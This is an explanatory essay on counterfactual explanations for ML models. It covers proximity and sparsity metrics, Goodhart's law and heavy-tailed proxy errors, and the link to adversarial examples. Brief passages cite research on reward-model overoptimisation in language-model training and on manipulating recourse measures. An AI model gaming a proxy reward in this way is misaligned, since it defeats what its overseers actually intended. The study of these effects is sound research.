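# Counterfactual explanations optimised for automated metrics: Goodhart's law and the gap to user value

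## How counterfactual explanations are generated and scored

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for a machine-learning model to decide otherwise. For example, a bank's model might reject an application for a $15,000 loan from a woman who earns $42,000 a year. The bank might tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of $46,000 and a request for $10,000. The application with those changes is the counterfactual, a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different, chosen output. She learns one place where the decision flips, but nothing about the model's inner workings. The other common kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. She could not learn from these scores what to change, because altering even the most important feature may not be enough to flip the decision,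 as Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*.

When the bank offers the counterfactual as advice on how to get the loan next time, researchers call it algorithmic recourse. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) splits the applicant's problem into two questions: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile. The first can be answered from the model alone, but the second also requires knowledge of how the applicant's circumstances affect one another (a new job may raise her income but reset her years with an employer) and some estimate of the effort each action takes. Karimi and colleagues argue that recourse should aim for the action that takes the least effort, and that this matters more to the person than the nearest profile.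 Yet the large majority of the more than fifty technical papers they survey look for profiles, because that takes fewer assumptions.

Researchers have published more than a hundred methods for producing counterfactuals. Most search for the smallest change to the input that flips the output, and their developers grade the results with scores that a computer can calculate without any users. The two most common scores are proximity, the distance between the original input and the counterfactual, and sparsity, the number of features that differ. Few of these developers have tested whether people find the best-scoring explanations useful.

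### Searching for the smallest change

The standard formulation comes from an article about European data protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted people to receive reasons for automated decisions without companies having to disclose or explain their models. Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues turned the procedure round: they held the weights fixed and adjusted the input. Their method looks for the counterfactual $x'$ that solves

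$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original application, $f_w$ is the model with its fixed weights $w$, and $y'$ is the output the applicant would like, such as an approval score above the bank's threshold. The squared term is a prediction loss, which is large when the model's output for $x'$ is far from the target and zero when the output reaches it. The term $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the original application and the altered one, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a missed target weighs against that distance. The algorithm solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again, until the output is close enough to the target. Because this search can get stuck in a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. Some later restatements attach $\lambda$ to the distance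 instead, so that a larger value gives distance more weight.

For the distance they proposed

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the features. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, that is, the median gap between people's values for feature $k$ and the median value of that feature. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale, and makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely from person to person. A sum of absolute differences like this one is an L1 distance. Minimising it tends to concentrate the change in a few features and leave the rest alone, whereas a sum of squared differences tends to spread small changes over all of them. Wachter and colleagues chose L1 for this reason, on the view that people more easily grasp an explanation with few changes.

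They also showed how much the result depends on the choice of distance. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Using the same model and students with two different distances, they then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, which ignores the different ranges of the features, the search changed one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. With the weighted L1 distance, it left the grade-point averages of all five example students unchanged. It instead changed the exam score and, for the two Black students, also race, which exposed the model's dependence on race.

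Later methods have the same aim but search differently. DiCE, introduced by Mothilal and colleagues, returns several counterfactuals at once. It minimises a prediction loss plus a distance term, minus a term that rewards variety within the set. It replaces the squared loss with one that stops penalising an output once it is safely past the threshold, because pushing the output to the extreme would require larger changes than the decision needs. It then undoes small changes in numerical features one by one, as long as the decision stays flipped.

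*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) starts from a real case instead. It finds the most similar person in the training data whom the model correctly placed in the other class, here an approved borrower, and copies that person's values into the application one feature at a time until the decision flips. In the proximity version, each step copies the value that moves the model's output furthest per unit of distance. Minimal-edit methods are algorithms like this, which look for the smallest change that flips the output.

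### From search target to score

Three scores appear in most evaluations. Validity is whether the changed input really gets the desired output from the model. For a set of $k$ counterfactuals, Mothilal and colleagues report it as a fraction:

$$\text{validity}=\frac{\text{number of distinct counterfactuals with the desired output}}{k}$$

Proximity is usually a normalised L1 distance. In the version that Brughmans and colleagues use, each numerical difference is divided by the range of its feature, so that no feature can contribute more than 1:

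$$\text{proximity}(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

A categorical feature, such as occupation, contributes 1 if it differs and 0 if it does not. Sparsity simply counts the features that differ, with $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equal to 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{sparsity}(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}(x_i\neq x'_i)$$

In both formulas, $d$ is the number of features, and a lower value means a smaller change. Some authors, including Mothilal and colleagues, reverse the signs so that higher is better.

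One measure of computational plausibility is closeness to the data, which Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compute as the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours among the training examples. Their trust score divides the counterfactual's distance from the nearest training examples of any other class by its distance from the nearest examples of its own predicted class. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) devised the original trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* to tell when a classifier's prediction is likely to be right, and it does not measure users' trust. Mothilal and colleagues define diversity as the average distance between the counterfactuals in a set, while Liedeker and colleagues define it as the statistical independence of the features that change within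 a single counterfactual.

The proximity score uses the same formula as the distance term in the objective of Wachter and colleagues, except that one divides by the range and the other by the median absolute deviation. A minimal-edit method therefore minimises the same quantity that its developers report as evidence of its quality. Brughmans and colleagues, for instance, built one version of their algorithm for sparsity, one for proximity and one for computational plausibility, then compared them with rival methods on the same three properties. The comparison covered 10 algorithms, 2 classifiers and 40 datasets, with 200 counterfactuals for each combination, or 160,000 in all. A test like this can show that one algorithm finds smaller changes than another, but not whether small changes make good explanations.

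Mothilal and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They deliberately made their evaluation formulas somewhat different from their loss function, and wrote that people must ultimately judge the explanations. The differences are modest, though. For numerical features, the search measures distance after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, while the evaluation measures it on the original scale.

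Recent papers still follow this practice. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) requires counterfactuals to make minimal changes and describes sparsity as an aid to interpretability. *DiCoFlex* (2025), which presents a method for generating varied counterfactuals, reports validity, proximity and sparsity alongside other scores. Its results also show trade-offs between the usual scores. The new method did better than its competitors on diversity, computational plausibility and proximity for numerical features but slightly worse on sparsity, and no method in the comparison was best on every score.

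### Why small changes seemed good

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) traces the preference for small changes to the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactual statements in terms of possible worlds. On his account, "if she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if, among the worlds where she strikes it, the match lights in those most like ours. Wachter and colleagues adopted the phrase "closest possible world" and took closeness to mean distance between rows of data. They acknowledged in a footnote that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between worlds without reaching agreement. Lewis's account therefore gives a reason to look for something close, but it does not establish that summing differences across the columns of a bank's records is the right way to measure closeness.

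Brughmans and colleagues trace the case for sparsity to psychology experiments which found that people can process only five to nine pieces of information at once. That is a good reason to avoid an explanation with thirty changes, but not to prefer one change to two, and candidates often differ by only that much. Researchers have not agreed on a number either. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, found that the few papers that specify one range from one or two changed features to between eight and thirty. Karimi and colleagues note that the value of sparsity is not generally accepted.

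Another argument for proximity is that smaller changes take less effort, which matters most for recourse. This is hard to dispute when only one feature changes, since a raise of $200 is easier to get than a raise of $10,000. When several features change, the argument depends on how effort compares across them, for example how much extra income is as hard to obtain as another degree. The proximity formula sets this comparison by default, treating a move through a quarter of one feature's range as equal to a move through a quarter of any other's, regardless of how much effort each would take a person.

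In the rejected applicant's case, suppose that incomes in the bank's data span $100,000, loan amounts span $20,000, and education is coded as five numbered levels, which span four steps. Suppose also that the model would approve either of two altered applications, so both are valid.

| Option | Change | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One more level of education | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 |
| B | Income up $4,000, loan down $5,000 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 | 2 |

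Option A scores better on both measures, and a minimal-edit method would return it. But many applicants would find B easier, because it requires a raise of just under ten per cent and a smaller loan, while A may require years of study. A student one term short of her degree might well choose A, and B would not help someone who needs the full $15,000. Neither score takes these differences between applicants into account.

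The ranking also depends on decisions that have little to do with the applicant. If the analyst treats education as a category, a change of level counts as 1, and option B ranks better on proximity but still worse on sparsity. If the analyst divides by the median absolute deviation instead, and applicants are spread evenly over each range, A's distance is 1 and B's is 1.16. If more than half of all applicants have the same level of education, the median absolute deviation for education is zero, and the formula fails because it divides by zero. None of these calculations include the time it takes to earn a degree.

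Mothilal and colleagues note that a new degree is "quite hard to obtain" compared with changes in other categorical features. They found no satisfactory distance for categorical features, so they counted any change as 1, though they thought users would ideally enter their own preferences. Karimi and colleagues distinguish distance from cost, the effort a person must make. Distance is usually the same in both directions, for example, but saving $500 is harder than spending it. One cost function in their survey measures how many percentiles of the population a person would have to move up. It assigns a higher cost to moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile in school grades than from the 50th to the 55th, on the assumption that rarer values are harder to reach.

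Wachter and colleagues themselves warned that the smallest change "may not always be the most helpful type of counterfactual". They suggested offering several different counterfactuals, and said that relevance would depend on factors such as whether a person can change the feature.

### What an explanation is for, and how rarely anyone checks

Claiming that a score misses what users value requires specifying what they value. Wachter and colleagues proposed that explanations should help a person understand a decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what would bring a better result in future. These aims can favour different counterfactuals. In one example from Mothilal and colleagues, a model would have recommended a defendant for bail if he had been white. This counterfactual is useless as advice, but it may be the most valuable one the search could find for someone who wants to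 contest the decision.

Measures of user value vary as much as the aims do. Liedeker and colleagues asked people whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Other researchers test whether people can predict what the model will do next, whether they would act on the advice, or whether they make better decisions with it. Almost nobody follows loan applicants to see whether they eventually get the loan. A result on one measure may not hold for another, since a person can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the model.

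Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real people to work on the real task, for instance doctors who use an explanation while diagnosing patients.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to alter it.
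- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formula that stands in for quality.

Proximity and sparsity belong to the functionally grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such formulas, which are cheap and quick to use, but thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the measure. They thought the formulas might also suit methods early in development or cases where experiments would be unethical. On their account, anyone who reports that a method gives sparser results is assuming that someone has already shown sparsity to be the right goal.

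Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 distinct counterfactual methods and found that 36 of 117 papers (31%) included a user study. Many of those studies tested counterfactuals in general. Of the 100 papers that presented a method, 25 tested it on people, which is consistent with the survey's other figure, that 21% of all 117 papers tested a specific method. Only 7 of the 100 compared one method with another in a user study.

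Later authors have reported these figures inconsistently. In the original, 31% of studies included any user study, 21% used one to test a specific method, and 7% used one to compare methods. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives 21% as the share with any user evaluation, and Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, put that share at about 21% of 100 studies. Delaney and colleagues keep the 31% but print it as 36 out of 127 papers, which would be 28%.

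The case for proximity and sparsity most needs studies that compare counterfactuals with one another. Keane and colleagues reported that most existing studies found counterfactuals useful, but these studies typically compared them with no explanation. That supports using counterfactuals in general but leaves open whether a closer one is better than a more distant one. They knew of no user study that had established which distance formula, if any, matches people's sense of how far apart two cases are. They also pointed out that a very close counterfactual can be nonsensical, such as a house with 2.312 rooms when the original has 2. In a footnote, they called it circular to define good explanations as close ones and then confirm their quality by measuring closeness. Even so, they considered distance a rough but reasonable proxy and proposed standard benchmarks for proximity and sparsity, supported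 by user tests.

A wider and more recent count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), gives an even lower figure. A database search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI of every kind. Of these, 253 mentioned some form of evaluation with people in their title or abstract, and 128 (0.7% of the total) had carried one out. This is probably an undercount, since a paper can include a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. An earlier survey of 300 papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found user evaluations in one paper out of five.

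### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later phrased the idea as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Proximity is literally a target, because it is a term in the function that the search minimises.

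Two different faults could explain that observation. The first is that the score was a poor proxy to begin with. In the loan example, proximity ranks a degree ahead of a smaller loan, and it would do so even if no algorithm had ever searched for low values. The second is a Goodhart effect, in which the optimisation itself weakens the connection between score and goal. Among ordinary pairs of applicants, a short distance might be a fair guide to low effort, but a search through thousands of altered applications for the shortest distance may still favour the cases where distance most understates effort. Theorists have described this mechanism formally.

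A poor proxy and a Goodhart effect call for different evidence and different remedies. If people's ratings of explanations barely correlate with proximity, then proximity is a poor proxy for those ratings, whatever the cause. To find a Goodhart effect, an experimenter has to vary how strongly the search optimises the score and see whether the link to user value weakens as optimisation increases. A better formula would fix a proxy that was poor from the start, but it might not fix a Goodhart effect, which can return with each new formula that a search minimises.

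## What theory says about optimising an imperfect score

When an algorithm optimises an imperfect score, results on the intended goal may improve almost as fast as the score, improve more slowly, stop improving or get worse, depending on the errors in the score and how hard the algorithm searches. Most of the theory comes from work on AI training and public policy, so applying it to counterfactual explanations requires some extra reasoning about what the errors are.

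### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the Goodhart effect, which often occur together. The paper does not discuss explanations, but the loan application can illustrate most of the variants.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Among thousands of altered applications, the one with the shortest distance probably takes less effort than most, but the formula is also likely to understate its effort. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and treats this variant as the easiest to deal with because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can lower their expectations to match.

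Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy worked. The proxy may be a simplification that is accurate enough only for ordinary cases, or its relationship to the goal may change beyond some point, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In the loan example, the search might produce a 22-year-old with eight years in her current job. The formula still assigns this combination a distance, but the applicant cannot reach it with any amount of effort. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

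Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without any learning. Researchers have studied this variant in recourse, where the proxy is the model's output and the goal is an improvement in the person's situation. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Taking cough drops may change the model's prediction, but it doesn't change the visitor's chance of being infected.

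König and colleagues tested how often recourse methods recommend such shortcuts, using four simulated datasets with 200 people in each of ten runs. In the three datasets where shortcuts were available, ordinary counterfactuals almost never improved people's real situation, and neither did a method that accounts for causal links between features. In a simulation of programmers applying for jobs, both methods recommended only polishing the applicant's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They never recommended a degree or more work experience, which would have made the applicant better qualified. A more accurate measure of effort would not fix this, because the shortcut really is easier.

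Advice like this can also stop working once enough people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that if many applicants inflate their GitHub activity, it no longer predicts skill, and a retrained model may reject the applicants who followed the advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) links this problem to Goodhart's law, using the example of a borrower who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score.

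Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. For example, if a regulator checks whether two groups of applicants face equally distant counterfactuals, a lender has a reason to shape its model so that the measured distances are equal. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a model's owner can make recourse look fair on such a measure when it is not.

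### The score as a goal plus a discrepancy

To work out when optimisation helps and when it harms, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a simple model:

$$M = G + \xi$$

$M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. For counterfactuals, $M$ could be proximity with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, and $G$ could be user value on the same scale. El-Mhamdi and Hoang start with a large pool of candidates and represent optimisation as keeping only the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest $M$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger optimisation. They ask how good the remaining candidates are on average, and whether $M$ and $G$ are still correlated among them.

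The simplest case is one in which the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected goal for a candidate whose measured score is $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \bigl(m-\mathbb{E}[G]-\mathbb{E}[\xi]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$$

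If both averages are zero and both variances are equal, this reduces to $m/2$. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected goal of 2 and an expected discrepancy of 2. Each extra point on the measure raises the expected goal by half a point. Gao and colleagues also prove that the formula holds approximately when the discrepancy is not normal but stays within narrow bounds.

The table shows this case for increasingly strong selection, with the goal and the discrepancy each having a standard deviation of 1.

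| Candidates kept | Average measured score | Average goal | Correlation of measure and goal among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The correlation falls even though the average value of the goal keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation eventually goes to zero, but so slowly that they call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

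### When large errors are common

The outcome changes if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does in a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined a discrepancy of this kind with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. They made the discrepancy so small overall that the measure and the goal were almost perfectly correlated across the whole pool. As selection became stricter, the average goal value of the selected items rose, then dropped sharply, and finally returned to 0.5, the average from picking at random. Along the way, the measure and the goal became negatively correlated among the top scorers.

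The reason is how far candidates overshoot the threshold. Because the goal is at most 1, a candidate can pass a threshold far above 1 only with a large discrepancy. Under the power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted, discrepancies above a large value exceed it by two thirds of that value on average. If the threshold is 10, a candidate with the best possible goal, 1, needs a discrepancy of at least 9. When it passes, it overshoots by 6 on average, for an average score of 16. A candidate with the worst possible goal, 0, needs a discrepancy of at least 10 and overshoots by 6.67 on average, for an average score of 16.67. Among candidates that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

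If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the average overshoot shrinks as the required value grows, so better candidates keep their advantage. If it is exponentially distributed, the average overshoot is the same for every candidate. The correlation then becomes exactly zero past a threshold, and further selection has no effect on the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that in the heavy-tailed case, keeping fewer than about the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive, even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. An algorithm that returns the best of several thousand candidates is far more selective than that.

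*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about training AI models on imperfect rewards. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, extreme selection returns the expected value of the goal to its unoptimised average. If the independent error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal grows without limit as selection increases.

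These results all assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption, and they do not assume any particular learning method either. They define four outcomes of ever stronger selection:

| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
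| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

"Strong" has a stricter meaning here than in the 2024 paper. The power-law example, in which the average goal returns to 0.5, counts as weak here, although it was strong by the 2024 paper's definition.

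Majka and El-Mhamdi work through two examples of dependence. In one, the goal and the discrepancy are both normal, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. For a high threshold $m$, the average goal among the candidates above it is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}\; m$$

The covariance changes how fast the goal rises, but the outcome is always benign. In the other example, the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. The average goal then falls to its minimum of zero, and falls faster when the tail is lighter. So a heavier tail is not always worse, because the outcome also depends on which candidates have the large errors.

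### The discrepancy in a search for counterfactuals

*The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) states the usual assumption in recourse that a counterfactual is more useful the less effort it takes. Minimal-edit methods measure distance instead of effort, so part of the gap between their scores and usefulness comes from differences in effort that distance doesn't capture. For example, the formula may rank getting a degree ahead of requesting a smaller loan, even though the degree takes far more effort.

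Implausible values are another part of the problem. Some methods therefore prefer counterfactuals in regions with many training examples, but this is only a partial solution. As *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) points out, such a check can show that someone might have these values, but not that this applicant can reach them. The formula also leaves out causal effects. It adds up the changes as if none affected the others, and it does not account for whether a change would make the applicant more likely to repay the loan.

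Whether this discrepancy has a heavy tail depends partly on how researchers measure user value. A distance normalised by range cannot exceed the number of features, and user value is also bounded if people rate explanations from 1 to 7. The difference between two bounded quantities is itself bounded, so it cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues note, however, that a bounded quantity can behave like a heavy-tailed one in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

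However, the discrepancy between distance and user value could be heavy-tailed if user value means the time or money an applicant would need to make a change. A counterfactual a short distance away could take her ten years, or be impossible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that a measure without extreme values can still have a heavy-tailed discrepancy if the goal has a long tail of very bad outcomes. They call this part of their argument speculative, because the goal and the discrepancy would then probably not be independent, and their theorems would not apply. A developer can remove some of the worst cases by forbidding changes to features such as age or place of birth. Researchers would need estimates of effort for a large and varied sample of possible changes to find out how heavy the remaining tail is.

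The search is also bounded, because a valid counterfactual cannot be closer than the nearest point at which the decision flips. The theorems describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict, so they may have little bearing on a search that stops well before that limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which concerns AI agents with imperfect goals, proves that sufficiently restrained optimisation of a proxy can improve on the status quo even where very strong optimisation would be disastrous.

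If the discrepancy between the score and user value has a light tail and is roughly independent of user value, a closer counterfactual will be better on average, though by less than its score suggests. A more thorough search will at worst waste computing time. Developers would do better to look for a better formula than to weaken the search, which would only make the explanations worse.

A light-tailed error is not enough, though, if the error is not independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the error is normal and averages zero at every level of the goal, but affects only middling candidates. The highest scores then go to middling candidates with large errors in their favour, and the goal stops improving. Something similar could happen with counterfactuals if the formula were accurate for very easy and very hard changes but erratic for those in between.

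### Telling a poor proxy from a Goodhart effect

A poor proxy and a Goodhart effect can look alike when a researcher examines only the final result. For example, if the discrepancy between the measure and the goal varies more than the goal and moves strongly against it, raising the measure lowers the goal. This would be a poor proxy rather than a Goodhart effect, because the measure would have been negatively correlated with the goal even before optimisation.

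*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to the classification that Manheim and Garrabrant later developed, argues that regressional Goodhart should not count as Goodhart's law. If average basketball ability keeps rising with height, then height is an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selects on it and no worse afterwards. The post suggests reserving the term for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure.

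The normal case shows why people disagree about whether the link survives selection. The expected goal rises by half a point for each point of the measure, however strict the selection, so the link is intact if judged by this slope. But selection lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.25. The slope is the better guide to whether optimisation helps, because it gives the improvement a person can expect from a better score.

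The correlation falls because of range restriction. Correlation depends on how much the measure varies in the sample. Selection removes most of that variation, but much of the variation in the goal remains because it has other sources. Height is probably a weaker predictor of playing ability in a professional league, where almost everyone is tall, than in the general population.

The same problem arises if researchers collect ratings only for counterfactuals that an algorithm has already optimised for proximity. All the distances are short, so they can explain little of the variation in ratings. A measure that has a correlation of 0.71 across all candidates could have a correlation of only 0.25 in such a sample. This low correlation could mean that proximity was never informative, or that it was and the algorithm has already made use of it. Adding unoptimised counterfactuals to the sample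 would help to distinguish these explanations.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses proxies as part of a wider analysis of risk, concludes that a proxy needs testing under the selection pressure it will face in use. Gao and colleagues did this for reward models, which are programs that score a language model's responses by predicting which ones people would prefer. They generated $n$ responses to a prompt, kept the one with the highest score from a proxy reward model, and then scored it with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. By varying $n$, they controlled the strength of optimisation. The larger model's score rose at first and later fell. It followed the curve

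$$R = s\,(a - b\,s), \qquad s=\sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $s$ grows with $n$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $s = a/(2b)$. The team chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart because, under their assumptions, regressional Goodhart could only slow the rise. Kwa and colleagues later examined other reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They suggest the decline came from dependence between the error and the goal. If so, checking the tail of a proximity score would not alone rule out a Goodhart effect.

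In a similar experiment with counterfactuals, the experimenter would generate a large pool of valid ones for each applicant without regard to distance, then draw 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 of them at random and keep the closest. Each participant would be randomly assigned to one of these four draw sizes, without knowing which, and the experimenter would measure user value in the same way for all four. Comparing two published algorithms would not isolate the effect of search strength, because they usually differ in other ways too.

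If user value stayed flat from the first level, proximity would be a poor proxy. If it rose throughout, optimising proximity would be worthwhile over the range tested. A rise followed by a decline would be clear evidence of a Goodhart effect. A rise followed by a plateau would be harder to interpret, because participants might have reached the top of the rating scale, or the distances might have stopped shrinking. The experimenter would therefore need to plot user value against the distance reached as well as the number of candidates. The mix of candidates in the pool would also matter, because almost any selection would look helpful if most of them were absurd.

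Such an experiment would be expensive. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people because they could not afford enough human judgements to trace the curve. Studying how people respond to counterfactuals would require paying for human judgements, although testing for a decline would take fewer levels of optimisation than fitting a formula.

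## What computer analyses show about the nearest counterfactuals

The closest input that flips a model's output may differ from the original in ways that mean nothing to a person. Security researchers were already producing such inputs when Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations. These inputs, called adversarial examples, have been altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. In one well-known case, an image classifier labelled a 3-D printed turtle as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", and they search for counterfactuals by minimising a prediction loss plus the distance from the original input, which attackers can also do to find adversarial examples.

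### Why the nearest flip can be a mistake

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explains why this search so often ends at an image that the model misclassifies. A classifier for handwritten digits, for example, takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels as input. There are more than $10^{1888}$ possible images of this size, and the standard training set contains 60,000. The classifier assigns a digit to every possible image, including those that look like static, but training makes it reliable only for images similar to those in the training set.

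Suppose the search starts from an image of a 3 and looks for the nearest image that the classifier labels as a 9. Real 3s and real 9s lie far apart, and most of the images between them are ones nobody has ever drawn. The classifier's labels for those images are unreliable, and some will be "9". Because the search returns the closest image labelled "9", the result will probably still look like a 3 to a person.

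Researchers disagree about why these wrong guesses lie so close to real images. One account, which Freiesleben credits to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that many models behave almost linearly, so tiny changes add up. Suppose each pixel runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 in the score. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the score, would raise it by 0.784, although nobody would notice the difference in the image. The same change to ten features would raise it by only 0.01. Other researchers have shown that adversarial examples can arise without linearity.

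Freiesleben expects fewer such mistakes in records like loan applications. These have fewer features, the features depend on one another in simpler ways, and a distance measure that favours changing few features tends to leave those dependencies intact. Mistakes can still occur. In one of his examples, a woman gets a loan by stating on the form that she has two more pets than she has. The number of pets has no bearing on whether she will repay, but the model uses it anyway.

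The two kinds of input are therefore related, but people dispute how closely. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) consider them formally equivalent but different in meaning, because a person can interpret a change in salary but not a change in pixel 412. Freiesleben objects that a classifier that was always right would have no adversarial examples but would still have counterfactuals, since some image of a 9 would be the closest to any given 3. By his definition, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. The usual search does not check which kind of input it has found.

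Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the methods themselves coincide. They assumed that the model's score $f(x)$ is roughly linear around the applicant, with slope $w$, and measured distance as the sum of squared differences. If the search reaches its target score $s$ exactly, the smallest change is

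$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

DeepFool, a standard attack on image classifiers, repeatedly applies the step

$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

The two are identical when $s$ is 0, the score at which the model assigns both outcomes equal probability. If the counterfactual search and an attack both used the L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues preferred, each would put the whole change into a single feature.

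The team then compared the methods on American census records and on records of criminal defendants. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. When the model was a neural network, the rankings from Wachter and colleagues' method had average correlations between 0.92 and 0.97 with those from DeepFool and another well-known attack, which shows that the methods tended to change the same features most. The comparison did not involve the people's true outcomes, so it does not show that the counterfactuals were mistakes.

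### Counterfactuals without support in the data

An earlier study, *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), came closer to measuring mistakes. It calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model classified correctly, and the model's output stays the same along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the desired output but there are no correctly classified training examples. For example, a model might approve applicants with incomes between $43,000 and $43,200 because of a quirk in its training, but reject everyone just above and below that range.

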